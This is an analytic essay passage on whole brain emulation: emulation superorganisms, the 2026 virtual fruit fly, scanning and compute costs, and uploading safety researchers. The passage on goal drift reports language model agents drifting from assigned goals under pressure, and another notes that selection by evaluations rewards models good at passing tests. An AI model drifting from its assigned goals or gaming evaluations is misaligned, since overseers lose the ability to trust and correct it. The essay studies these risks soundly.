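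TsviBT considers such drift much more likely with emulations than with other ways of raising human intelligence. The regions beneath the cortex matter most for values, but their more varied structure makes them harder to model. Engineers would fill the gaps with whatever seemed to work. Salamon warns that edited brains "can become inhuman fast".

Supporters of the evolutionary method hope that an upload would become clever enough to improve itself safely before its values had changed much. They suggest pausing for a long time between rounds so that each generation can study the problem, or stopping after a modest gain and having the improved uploads design safe AI instead. Testing might slow the process anyway, because the only reliable way to measure a mind may be to give it hard problems and wait. Other emulations running at the same speed would then have plenty of time to notice trouble.

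Both precautions fail if a rival does not slow down, so supporters would prefer tight regulation or a monopoly on the technology. The people involved might also be incautious. Early scanning will probably destroy the brain, so it would attract volunteers who tolerate risk. Anyone who runs the algorithm must also be willing to create large numbers of broken copies of themselves.

People also disagree about how bad a partial failure would be. An upload starts with human values, so supporters argue that losing some of them might still leave a future much better than extinction. Critics imagine a mind that still wants people around and enjoys power but has lost its compassion, which could be worse than extinction. I think the critics are right that keeping most human values doesn't necessarily lead to a mostly good outcome, because the outcome depends on which values are missing.

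### Resetting copies to keep them loyal

In Shulman's account, a superorganism would counter drift by starting again from a trusted saved state. It would test that state exhaustively, put copies of it in staged situations, and inspect the emulation software directly. Every new copy would begin with the saved state's loyalties and would accept deletion before experience could change those loyalties much.

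Language models already drift in a similar way. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) describes tests in which models pursued an assigned goal over very long sessions while facing competing goals. All the models drifted more when the task required them to adapt over a long time and when the testers put pressure on them. Starting a new session clears whatever has built up in the old one, much as a reset would for an emulation.

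However, a copy that is reset to its saved state loses what it has learned, so a superorganism can improve only by adopting new templates, each of which might have different values. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) uses a mathematical model to make a related point about populations of AI systems. Human control can change how common each type is at the start, but not which type selection later favours. If the fastest-growing type is missing, selection alone cannot produce it, so it can appear only if someone introduces new types. A superorganism that only copied one saved state would not introduce any, but one that experimented with new templates would do so regularly.

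Loyalty tests would catch some of the bad templates, but choosing templates by test results also rewards copies that are good at passing tests. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI models face this pressure whenever developers use evaluations to choose which ones to build on. Training can offer some protection. In the model in *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), agents with more experience of following rules are slower to abandon them when later training rewards only task performance, although some violations can appear before the agents' general disposition changes.

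### Why superorganisms might take over

At Hanson's subsistence wages, a small advantage determines who can afford to keep running. If an emulated lawyer needs $10,000 a year to pay for her hardware and a superorganism can do her work for $9,000, her wage falls to $9,000 and she can no longer cover the bill.

Shulman adds that superorganisms would profit more easily from their experiments. An improved emulation that copied itself without limit would drive its own wages down to subsistence and never recover the cost of the research. A firm could try to rely on patents, but thieves would have a much stronger motive to steal a skilled worker than today's software. Members of a superorganism could agree to limit their copying. They would benefit most if the improvements suited only their own kind of brain.

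Recruits might not be hard to find. Some people would accept deletion because they believe they survive in their copies, and others would accept it as a soldier accepts the risk of death for a country. Shulman argues that even an emulation who cared only about her own future selves would have a reason to start a superorganism. If she is about to become two copies and cares equally about both, she will want each to care about the other as much as about itself.

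A country could ban superorganisms, but Shulman thinks a country without such a ban might grow so fast that it could soon overpower the rest. It might also be more willing to fight. He imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction, one made up of superorganisms and the other of individuals who care about their own survival. Whichever strikes first destroys the other completely, but retaliation kills 90 per cent of the attacker's inhabitants. If the individuals attacked, each would face a nine in ten chance of death. Members of a superorganism already accept deletion every day, and they could replace their losses as they built new hardware with the spoils of war. Recovering from a tenth of the original population takes a little over three doublings, or three to four months if the economy doubles monthly.

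The example leaves out some reasons for restraint. Hanson expects emulations to fear war's destruction even if they do not fear death. An enemy could also target the archives of saved states, which a superorganism could not replace. Any biological people in the attacking country would have no saved states, so nine in ten of them would die permanently. Their safety would depend on how much the superorganism cared about them.

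### Policing agreements

The same stable loyalties could help prevent such a war. Two governments that distrust each other might refuse each other's inspectors for fear of spies. Shulman proposes joint teams with copies from both sides, running inside a program whose code anyone can read. All members would see the same evidence, and each could alert the outside world independently. Their messages would be public and very short, so nobody could hide a code in them. The team would regularly return to its saved state and forget any military secrets it had seen. Hanson describes similar police copies, which study private information and report only the crimes they find.

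If enough superorganisms joined, this system could grow into a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. Shulman thinks emulations might want a singleton so that they could escape ruthless competition among themselves. The loyal copies could enforce a ban on dangerous weapons or a liberal constitution, but they could equally well keep a dictatorship in power forever. Every resident might even have a watcher, although if each watcher needed as much hardware as a resident, the watchers would use half of all the hardware that runs minds. Shulman advises selecting and training the first emulations carefully, because their values might last.

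### Hanson's reply

In a 2011 blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replied that property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains without shared values. Copies could agree to the terms of their lives before they existed, including an end when they could no longer pay for hardware. Emulations would already need property rights to protect themselves from other people's copies, so applying them within a family of copies would cost little extra. This is convincing for peak-state copying, since a lawyer who has agreed to work for an hour and then end does not have to share her employer's values. It is less convincing for experiments that leave most copies damaged, because a sensible person would want much better terms before agreeing to take part.

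He also warned that innovation would suffer if one central emulation allowed only brief copies of itself. Copies who adapt to different jobs may be impossible to merge, and the copy with the best average performance may be worse at each job than a specialist. A superorganism could keep a separate template for each trade, but the templates' values might then diverge. This seems to me his strongest objection, because only the gains from innovation accumulate.

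His claim that more loyalty would reduce mental agility is weaker. He reasoned that evolution has long shaped people to fit into loyal teams, so making them more loyal must sacrifice something else. But human teams have almost never consisted of exact copies, so there has been little selection for traits suited to such teams. The cells of a body and the workers in an ant colony are much more closely related than most human teammates, and they routinely sacrifice themselves.

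Finally, Hanson observed that people share values closely in a family or firm and much less in a nation, so superorganisms might be somewhat larger than today's organisations without covering the world. Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, gives a reason to expect larger ones. Companies stop growing partly because coordination costs rise faster than the number of employees, and many of those costs arise because employees want different things. Copies with the same aims would avoid those costs, but they would still have to tell each other what they had learned, and a million identical copies could do that badly. Hanson is right that efficiency alone does not lead to a single world power, and Shulman's case for one also needs a military victory or a treaty.

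Wei Dai was writing about purpose-built AI, and Shulman had already extended his own argument to intelligent software in general in a 2010 Oxford talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*. AI companies now run vast numbers of copies of one model and start each new conversation from the same saved state, without having to find a person who would agree to it. When they train a model, they can also calculate which way to adjust its parameters, whereas experiments on an emulated brain would mostly be trial and error. Superorganisms could therefore outcompete other digitised humans and still fall behind AI. Salamon calls emulation "not a stable state" because emulated researchers could design AI faster than biological ones. Since its members would already have agreed to sacrifice themselves, a superorganism that cared mainly about output would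 then have good reason to replace them with AI.

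## The fruit-fly emulation of 2026 and the distance to a human one

Hanson and Shulman both assume working emulations. The closest anyone has come to building one is a virtual fruit fly. Andregg (2026) announced it on 8 March in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, on behalf of Eon Systems, a small San Francisco company. Andregg called it "a real uploaded animal" and a step towards human uploads that could keep up with AI. In the company's video, the fly follows taste cues towards banana slices, stops to clean itself when virtual dust settles on it, then walks on and starts to eat.

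### A brain model in a simulated body

Eon Systems' team took most of the parts for its virtual fly from other researchers' published work, which it credits in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). Philip Shiu, now a member of the team, and colleagues published the brain model in *Nature* in 2024. It covers the 139,255 neurons and roughly 50 million connections in FlyWire, a wiring diagram (connectome) of an adult fly's brain.

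Each neuron in the model follows a rule called leaky integrate-and-fire. It adds up the signals that reach it, while the total gradually leaks away. If the total passes a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a signal to every neuron it connects to, and the total resets to zero. The number of synapses between two neurons determines the signal's strength. The signal excites or inhibits the receiving neuron depending on the chemical the sending neuron releases, which AI software predicted from microscope images.

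The body, NeuroMechFly, also came from another laboratory. It has 87 joints and a shape taken from an X-ray scan of a real fly, and it moves in a physics simulator that calculates forces and contact with the ground.

Brain and body exchange information every 15 milliseconds. When dust lands on the antennae, for example, the program activates the touch neurons there. Activity spreads through the wiring to neurons that carry commands from the brain towards the body and, in living flies, trigger grooming. When these neurons fire, the program makes the forelegs brush the antennae. The movement changes what the fly senses in the next cycle.

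### What the team added by hand

Separate programs, not the wiring diagram, produce the leg movements. More than 1,000 neurons carry commands out of a fly's brain, and Eon uses only a handful of them. Two steer the fly, another sets its walking speed, and others start grooming or feeding. The programs, which learned to walk by imitating real flies, turn these few signals into joint movements. Eon compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine.

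The comparison is fair, but it means the emulated brain contributes little to the most lifelike part of the video. The fly would walk just as convincingly if a person with a joystick supplied the steering signals. Barrientos writes in *Scientists Upload Complete Fruit Fly Brain to Digital Body* that the fly walks and grooms without AI training, but the walking did require AI training.

The team also chose by hand how strongly each stimulus activates the sensory neurons and how far a given rate of firing turns the body, and it calls these choices somewhat arbitrary. A published model of the fly's visual system feeds signals into the brain model, but they hardly affect the virtual fly's behaviour, and Eon describes them as "decorative". The brain model responds to an approaching predator by activating escape neurons, but the virtual body cannot yet flee.

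Learning is the most important thing missing from the model. Its connections never change, so the simulated fly cannot form long-term memories. It also has almost nothing corresponding to hunger, tiredness or hormones, all of which change how a living fly reacts. For example, a fly that has just eaten responds to sugar differently from a hungry one.

### The 91 per cent figure

Andregg writes that the fly has "91% behavior accuracy" but does not define the term. The announcement attributes the result to the wiring, the synapse counts, the map of which neurons excite and which inhibit, and the firing rule. All four belong to the 2024 brain model, which had no body. The figure is therefore most likely the share of that model's predictions that matched experiments on living flies. The number itself is also in doubt, because the launch text in Human Progress' *The first multi-behavior brain upload*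 gives the 2024 model's accuracy as 95 per cent.

Eon's technical account contains neither figure and describes no test of the virtual fly against living ones. The 91 per cent is not evidence that the virtual fly does what a real fly would do nine times out of ten.

A high score can also be easier to get than it sounds. Suppose researchers switch on 100 neurons one at a time and 90 have no effect on feeding. A model that always predicted "no effect" would be right 90 per cent of the time without containing any information about the brain. Judging a score of 91 per cent therefore requires knowing how many of the correct predictions were surprising.

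### Whether the fly counts as an upload

The published standards support Kenneth Hayworth's warning to Eon. The emulated fly fails the minimum standard set by Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, because its connections never change.

In their roadmap *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) distinguish an emulation of a typical member of a species from an emulation of a particular individual. The first must show the full range of the species' behaviour and be able to learn. The second must also keep most of the original's memories and skills, so that someone who knew the animal could recognise it. Eon's fly shows a few behaviours and learns nothing, so it does not yet qualify as an emulation of a typical fly, whereas a digitised human would have to meet the stricter standard for an individual.

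Neuroscientists also disagree with Andregg about what the demonstration implies. Andregg takes it as evidence that the wiring holds most of the information an emulation needs. But in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, Davy Deng, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argues that wiring alone is not enough. His evidence is a much smaller animal, the worm *C. elegans*. Researchers have long had its complete wiring diagram, but nobody has managed to emulate its brain activity.

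The two results are compatible. Feeding and grooming are fairly fixed responses to a taste or a touch, and wiring may be enough to predict them. Neither behaviour tests whether the model could learn a route or recover a memory. Eon's technical account is more cautious on this point than Andregg's announcement. In it, Eon states that the results do not prove that structure alone can produce everything a fly does, and expects that a wider range of behaviour will need more recordings and training.

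Jeffrey Brown II, who works in the same MIT laboratory as Deng, points out that scientists have not agreed on what would make an emulation good enough. Eon responds that it is drafting a framework for specifying how faithful an emulation is and will ask others to comment. Because Eon markets itself on uploading, it has an interest in how strict that framework is, so tests designed by outside laboratories would be more convincing.

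### Newer maps of the fly

Andregg blames some of the shortcuts on FlyWire, which covers only the brain, and says Eon plans to scan a brain and body together. Other groups have since filled in part of the gap. *A connectomics milestone*, by two Google researchers (Januszewski and Jain, 2026), presents a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, which the Janelia research campus and Google published with collaborators in September. The map has about 166,700 neurons and includes the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. The cord's circuits turn commands from the brain into leg movements, so a future virtual fly could use real wiring where Eon used trained controllers.

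Another map, published in June 2026, traces how the fly's nervous system connects to the rest of its body. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, it suggests that many local circuits share control of behaviour, with less direction from the brain than researchers had assumed. If so, Eon's emulation leaves out some of the circuitry that decides what the fly does, as well as the circuitry that produces its movements. This matters less for a human upload, since people with a severed spinal cord still think and remember normally.

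### Scanning 86 billion neurons

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, roughly 600,000 times as many neurons and more than three million times as many connections as FlyWire contains. The McGovern Institute reports that mapping the fly's brain took hundreds of scientists six years. Nobody has mapped even a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, and researchers expect mapping one to take another 10 to 15 years.

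Electron microscopes can do the job but are slow. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that scanning a whole mouse brain would take 80 microscope-years, or four years with twenty machines. The human brain has 2,400 times the volume, so scanning it would take about 190,000 microscope-years and cost about $100 billion.

Expansion microscopy might be much cheaper. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells it 16 to 24 times in each direction, making the synapses visible under an ordinary light microscope. The best existing set-up is even slower than electron microscopy, and would need about 900,000 microscope-years for a human brain. Faster light microscopes exist, but their resolution is not yet fine enough. If engineers could combine that speed with the necessary resolution, the memo estimates that a scan would take 16,000 microscope-years and cost about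 $4 billion.

Storing the images would also be expensive. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) calculates that images of a human brain, at one byte for each cube 18 nanometres wide, would fill 206 million terabytes. The disks would have cost about $2.3 billion in 2023. Halving the width of the cubes multiplies the data by eight, so at 10 nanometres the disks would cost about $13 billion. The wiring diagram would take up only a few thousand terabytes. A project could save money by deleting images once software had traced the wiring in them, but it could not then go back to check for mistakes.

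Until recently, checking the traced neurons cost far more than imaging the brain. Schons cites a 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust that estimated imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and human proofreading $7–21 billion. Software is quickly reducing the cost of proofreading. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish.

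At $100 per neuron, a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace than a fish's. But *Comparative prospects* also cites a tracing program, RoboEM, that costs 400 times less than equally accurate human annotation. If the whole job became 400 times cheaper, it would cost about $21 billion, which a government could afford.

### What a wiring diagram leaves out

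The worm *C. elegans* illustrates a problem that money would not solve. It has 302 neurons, and researchers have had its wiring diagram for nearly four decades. Yet the most advanced model of the whole animal, BAAIWorm, reproduces basic movement but cannot learn. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the recordings of the worm's neurons, which are too limited to show how each neuron affects the others and come from different worms.

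An electron microscope shows the shape of a synapse but not which receptor proteins it contains, so two synapses that look alike may behave differently. Expansion microscopy can reveal some of these proteins, typically four to six in one pass and up to about twenty in several, but each pass adds time and cost. Researchers do not know which details matter, and they cannot rescan for an important one they missed because scanning destroys the brain.

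Recordings from the living brain could fill in some of what the scan misses, but Zanichelli and colleagues find that no method has yet captured every spike from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain. Researchers have recorded about a million of a mouse's 70 million neurons at once.

Human recordings are much coarser. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (November 2026) reported on a plan to collect data for five years and train a model of the human brain on it, and noted doubts about whether the model would be feasible or useful. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes ten rounds of experiments. In the first, volunteers watch, listen to, remember and describe scenes. A powerful MRI scanner records where their brains are active, and magnetic sensors record the timing of the activity.

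Stanford's project has recordings but no wiring diagram, which is nearly the reverse of Eon's. Each signal averages over thousands of neurons or more, and many different circuits could produce the same average. A model trained on these signals might predict brain activity well enough to help doctors, but it would be what Zanichelli and colleagues call a simulation, not a digitised version of any of the volunteers.

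### Keeping old memories and forming new ones

A scan might preserve memories before anyone knew how to make an upload learn. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) reports that 17 of 21 people who work on preserving bodies and brains agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of connections between neurons and their strengths. They are probably more optimistic about such work than most neuroscientists are. But if they are right, a sufficiently detailed scan would contain most of a person's long-term memories.

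To form new memories, the emulation also needs rules for how its synapses change. Some changes last less than a second and others last for years, and the long-lasting ones depend on chemistry inside the cell that researchers understand poorly. The microscopes that show synapses in enough detail destroy the tissue, so researchers can photograph each synapse only once and cannot watch it change.

The memo suggests growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them, and destroying them at set times to see what has changed. A million such measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion, but nobody knows how many it would take to work out the rules by which synapses change. The measurements might have to be made only once, since people probably differ much more in their wiring than in these rules.

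Small errors in these rules might not be obvious on the first day. The memo compares their effects to those of long-term drug use, which can change a person's mood, personality and ability to learn while leaving them recognisable. An upload with such errors could pass an interview about its past and then fail to master a new subject. It would struggle to keep pace with AI, because doing so depends more on learning than on what the person knew when they died.

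### Computing needs

How much computing an emulation needs depends on how much detail it must include. Sandberg and Bostrom asked their workshop participants how much detail was needed, and most chose one of the three levels in this table. The dates are when Sandberg and Bostrom expected a $1 million computer to be fast enough. The earlier date in each range assumes that computing prices fall as they had for supercomputers, and the later date assumes that they fall as they had for ordinary computers.

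| Level of detail | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | When each neuron fires and the state of each synapse | 10^18 | 2019–2042 |
| Electrophysiology | Also voltages, currents and ion channels in each part of a neuron | 10^22 | 2033–2068 |
| Metabolism | Also the concentrations of about 100 chemicals in each part | 10^25 | 2044–2087 |

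The electrophysiology estimate is based on dividing the brain's neurons into 10^15 small compartments and updating each one 10,000 times a second, with 1,000 operations per update. Multiplying these gives 10^22 operations a second. Metabolism needs a thousand times more because there are ten times as many compartments, each with a hundred chemicals to update. Eon's fly is simpler than any of the three because its synapses have no changing state.

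Newer estimates are lower. A model with five compartments per neuron needs about 1.4 × 10^19 operations per second, almost all of them for synapses. Most synapses are idle at any moment, and by the memo's calculation, a program that skipped the idle ones and used less precise numbers would need at most 10^18. Large clusters of graphics chips have already run simplified networks of nearly human size, but these lacked the wiring of an actual human brain, so the runs tested only the hardware.

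Zanichelli and colleagues now consider memory and the connections between chips bigger obstacles than processing speed. The state of a human brain's synapses would take up 3,000 to 5,000 terabytes, all of which must be in fast memory. The memo estimates that one emulation running at normal speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each. The lower figure looks optimistic, since 3,000 terabytes would fill 37,500 chips without compression.

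Andregg argues that an upload could keep up with AI because transistors are a billion times faster than neurons. But a neuron has about 2,000 connections on average, and many of them would run between chips. An emulation at ten times normal speed would have to send ten times as many signals between chips every second, so the network might limit its speed long before the transistors did.

The first uploads would also be very expensive. If one needed 20,000 chips and each chip rented for $2 an hour, it would cost $350 million a year to run. Hanson's argument about wages works only once an upload costs about as much as a worker. Sandberg and Bostrom found that the memory a dollar could buy grew tenfold every 4.8 years. At that rate, the cost would fall to the $10,000 in the earlier lawyer example after about 22 years. There would also be few uploads. The memo projects that the world will have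 the equivalent of 40 million H100s at the end of 2026, enough for 2,000 uploads if the chips do nothing else.

AI can match the brain's abilities without copying how it works. After consulting more than 30 experts, Open Philanthropy concluded that 10^15 operations per second are probably enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain. That is a thousandth of what the least demanding level in the table requires. An upload would use most of its computing to reproduce the way a brain happens to work, while an AI of equal ability could use the same chips to run many copies of itself or to think faster.

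### Forecasts for the first human emulation

In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded, mainly from trends in computer prices, that human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if modelling the brain's electrophysiology is detailed enough. A more precise forecast, a 50 per cent chance by 2064, is sometimes attributed to the roadmap but comes from Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014).

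Sandberg's model simulates 100,000 possible futures. Each uses randomly chosen values for how much detail an emulation needs, the project's budget (between $1 million and $1 billion), how fast computers improve, and how long scanning and neuroscience take. Emulation arrives once computing, scanning and neuroscience are all ready. Of the futures in which it arrives, half have it before 2064, a quarter before 2053, and only 2.4 per cent before 2040. In a fifth of all the futures, computers never become powerful enough.

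The 2064 date assumes that emulation arrives at all, and Sandberg warns that the model largely combines his own guesses. Hanson complained in *Computing cost floor soon* that computing costs in the model soon stop falling. He was discussing an earlier version, in which different price data gave a median of 2059.

The model also shows that the order the technologies arrive in could matter more than the date. If powerful enough computers arrive last, the first emulations will be scarce and slow, and emulations of smaller animals will have provided years of warning. If neuroscience comes last, cheap computers will already be available, and a single breakthrough could produce huge numbers of fast emulations almost at once. Computing has improved a great deal since 2014, while the rules of learning remain unknown, so a sudden arrival now looks more likely than it did then. However, AI companies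 would already be using most of the computers.

Recent forecasts rest on expert judgement and differ little. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (May 2026) puts human emulation "a few decades away", in line with Schons. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) suggests that brains with fewer than a million neurons could be emulated this decade for a few hundred million dollars. That includes the fly brain, and a proper emulation of it would be the best available test of whether the longer-term forecasts are realistic.

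### Whether AI would shorten the wait

All these forecasts could be far too late if AI takes over the research. AI has so far helped most with tracing, where it replaced people who followed each neuron by eye. It could also design experiments and write faster simulations. Zanichelli and colleagues count fewer than 500 people in the world who work directly on brain emulation, so the extra labour could matter a great deal.

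AI cannot speed up all of the work. Fixing, swelling and staining tissue takes several weeks, and neurons grown in a dish take months to mature. Before scanning a person, a careful team would emulate at least one mouse and check that the emulation learned and behaved like the original. By the memo's estimate, this work would take about a year. That could fall to around six months, but only with about $10 billion of equipment and no failures. According to the memo, even a superintelligence probably could not avoid the slicing by scanning a living brain, because no known signal could carry that much information out without damaging the tissue.

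Testing might well take longer than building. To find out whether an emulated mouse still resembles the original after a year, researchers have to keep a living mouse for a year to compare it with. They could shorten the test, but then they would be uploading people without knowing whether their personalities would last. Some dying volunteers with no other hope would probably accept that risk.

The help also depends on AI getting there first. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that prediction markets and models based on computing trends point to the 2030s for AI that can do most economically valuable work. The latest large survey of AI researchers, conducted in 2023, gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. That date may be too late, because Sarma and colleagues find that forecasts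 made by several different methods have been moving earlier.

Purpose-built AI is therefore arriving before digitised humans, probably by a wide margin. AI now does research that the best mathematicians could not, while the most advanced emulation is of an insect and cannot remember where it found food. If people had to develop human emulation without AI's help, the first digitised human might come decades after human-level AI. With AI's help the gap could shrink to a year or two, but AI would have kept improving during that time, and it would control or at least run much of the industry that the digitised human depended on.

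## The proposal to run human researchers at high speed

If human-level AI comes first, people may have only a few years to make it safe. David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher better known as davidad, has proposed uploading some capable researchers and running them so fast that they could do decades of work on AI safety while AI companies did a few years' worth. At a workshop in Oxford, Dalrymple presented this as the first concrete plan he had seen that might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding.

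He discussed the plan with Sandberg and with Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023). The host compared it to OpenAI's plan to build an automated safety researcher. Unlike that researcher, an upload would start out as a person, so people might have more reason to trust its goals.

### Six hundred thousand microscopes

Dalrymple argues that a scan could ignore most of what is inside a neuron, but not the proteins in its membrane that turn incoming chemicals into voltages. People can react in a fraction of a second, so single neurons must respond faster still. Chemicals spread too slowly to carry signals at that speed, except across the tiny gap at a synapse. All other signals must therefore be electrical, and in brain tissue voltages exist only across cell membranes. Dalrymple thinks at least dozens of kinds of these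 proteins matter, and he put the chance that they would become an obstacle at about 70 per cent.

To make these proteins visible, technicians would swell the brain elevenfold in each direction, which turns 1,400 cubic centimetres of tissue into about 1.9 cubic metres. A suitable microscope scans roughly 10^-14 cubic metres a second, so one machine would need six million years. Finishing in ten years would take 600,000 microscopes, which would cost $120 billion at $200,000 each. Mass production would lower the price, and if it fell by a fifth every time output doubled, the last microscopes would cost 1.4 per cent as much as the first.

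A synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays, might do the job with $3 billion of equipment if engineers made the method ten times faster. X-rays show the shapes of cells but very few of their proteins. This cheaper plan would therefore work only if researchers could infer which proteins are at a synapse from its size and the type of cell, and they would need the slower microscopes to find out whether they can.

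The argument from reaction times also has a problem that more money would not solve. It covers thinking that takes a few seconds, but research takes months, and people who learn over months change their synapses. In the comments, Dalrymple wrote that he knew of no method likely to produce uploads that could learn or form memories. Uploads without these abilities might still be useful if managers could divide hard research into short tasks and give each one to a worker who remembers nothing of the others. Dalrymple was very unsure about this idea, which researchers call factored cognition. He also thought that even uploads that could form memories would not save the world, which is partly why he no longer pursues uploading.

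Commenters disagreed about how much a forgetful upload could do. One imagined copying a mathematics olympiad gold medallist on the way into the exam and guessed that the copy would do about as well as the original. Another replied that the medallist had done most of the figuring out during months of study beforehand, and that a forgetful upload could not do the same for a new subject.

### Why supporters would trust an upload more

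Supporters expect an upload to keep the goals and scruples of the person it came from. Developers of a purpose-built AI have less evidence about its goals, because they train it to produce good outputs, and very different goals can lead to the same outputs during training.

The same worry came up in the 2023 discussion when the host suggested, as a shortcut, training a large network to predict a brain's activity, much as a language model predicts words. The others feared that such a network would match a person in familiar situations but behave unpredictably in new ones. An emulation copies the processes that cause the behaviour, so its makers would have less need to guess how it would behave. People also have long experience of how human minds fail and know many of the signs that something is seriously wrong with one.

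*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* disputes that this makes uploads more trustworthy. Engineers can see much more of a language model's internal states than of a brain's, and they will have put far more effort into designing and testing the model. A small error in how an emulation's synapses change might produce someone who is effectively drunk or insane. Even a perfect copy of a decent person might not stay trustworthy in circumstances no human has faced.

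Trust also depends on how engineers deal with what they do not understand. If they don't know how synapses learn, they could train a substitute until the emulation performs well. The upload would then form its later opinions using a mechanism that was not copied from the original person. It might act like the original for half a minute, then gradually become a different person as it learned.

### What speed can and cannot do

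An upload running a hundred times faster than normal could spend 167 years on a problem in twenty months, without retiring or having to train a successor. But mathematicians had that long to work on the Riemann hypothesis, without success, before Alpöge and Claude proved it.

Their failure shows that extra time can be a slow way to get an insight, though it doesn't rule out that a human could have found a proof in another century. A weak chess player who thinks longer about each move will play better, but only up to a point, after which they spend the extra time re-examining the same bad plans. If a problem requires keeping more ideas in mind at once than human memory can hold, a faster human will also get stuck, unless the problem can be broken into parts.

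AI safety research is also difficult because no program can check its answers the way Lean checks a proof. One commenter on Dalrymple's plan guessed that ordinary researchers given a hundred years would choose a solution that sounded plausible but didn't work, and that everyone would then die. Copies of a few people would have the same blind spots, so adding copies could make the group more confident without making it right more often.

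Another commenter thought that researchers without upgrades could probably solve the problem in a hundred years, if it can be solved at all. The pessimist had more hope for upgraded uploads than for fast ones. But upgraded uploads would no longer be ordinary human minds, and would face the same risk of changed values as the copies in Shulman's experiments.

Early uploads probably could not run at 100 times normal speed in any case. The software has to update the neurons 10,000 times for every second of simulated time, and all the chips must finish one update before any of them starts the next. By the memo's estimate, the calculation alone takes about 11 microseconds per update on 20,000 chips. Running at five times normal speed allows 20 microseconds per update, but running at ten times allows only 10, which is too short. Running at 100 times would allow one microsecond, which is about how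 long a message takes to travel from one chip to another and back.

The memo therefore puts the limit at about five times normal speed. That would still be useful before a deadline, since a researcher with two calendar years left would have ten years to think. But it is a much smaller advantage than the plan's supporters had in mind, and no simulation has come close to that speed. In 2024, a network of 86 billion simplified neurons ran on 14,000 chips at about 1/120 of normal speed.

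### The same chips used for an upload or for AI

AI can also be copied and run fast, so uploads have to compete on results per unit of computing. Suppose a government spends $350 million to rent 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips for a year. On this kind of program, the chips together perform roughly 10^18 operations per second. According to the memo, an AI agent built on a leading 2026 model needs 8 to 16 of these chips. At ten chips each, the government could run 2,000 agents all year.

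How much upload time it could provide instead depends on how closely the software must imitate a brain. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists published estimates of the computing needed to replicate the brain's relevant activity, which range from 10^12 to 10^28 operations per second. The table uses Sandberg and Bostrom's three levels of detail and Open Philanthropy's figure of 10^15 for matching the brain's abilities. K. Eric Drexler also considers that figure sufficient.

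| What the software reproduces | Operations per second for one upload | Upload time from one year of computing | AI agent-years for each upload year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the brain's abilities | 10^15 | 1,000 years | 2 |
| Spiking network | 10^18 | 1 year | 2,000 |
| Electrophysiology | 10^22 | 53 minutes | 20 million |
| Metabolism | 10^25 | 3 seconds | 20 billion |

At 10^18, the government gets one upload. That figure is also about the memo's estimate for an efficient program with fairly detailed neurons. The cluster is sized to hold the upload in memory, so its chips would have spare processing power and might run the upload up to five times faster. AI would still provide at least 400 agent-years for each upload year. If an agent's year of work were worth only a hundredth of a human researcher's, the 2,000 agents would equal twenty researchers, while the upload would equal one to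 five.

Uploads come close to AI only at a compute requirement of 10^15, and a program that needs so little compute would hardly be an emulation any more. Each of the thousand copies would have twenty chips, so engineers would have to shrink each copy's state from thousands of terabytes to 1.6 terabytes. They might do this by training a small network to imitate the full emulation. The memo offers a guess that the network could imitate the next few seconds of behaviour, with much less confidence that it could imitate how someone's beliefs develop over months. To collect the training data, engineers might have to run the original upload through years of experience, which raises moral questions.

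One commenter on Dalrymple's plan assumed that all the world's computers together could perform 10^22 operations per second. The idea would not work at that capacity, because the computers could run just under 10,000 uploads at the spiking level and at most one at the electrophysiology level.

Uploads would also cost more than living people. At one to five times normal speed, an hour of an upload's thinking would cost $8,000 to $40,000, while a senior professional charges about $200. For the price of one uploaded safety researcher, a government could hire at least forty biological ones. The upload is the better choice only if the work has to happen in sequence and time is very short.

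### What an upload would have to match

Running many AI agents does not help with a problem that none of them can solve. This was a serious limitation in 2023, when Dalrymple and the others discussed the plan, because GPT-4, then the best language model, could not solve olympiad problems. By late 2026, AI had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis and had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption in computer science about how long certain logic problems take to solve. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Lance Fortnow, October 2026) reports that OpenAI's result came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

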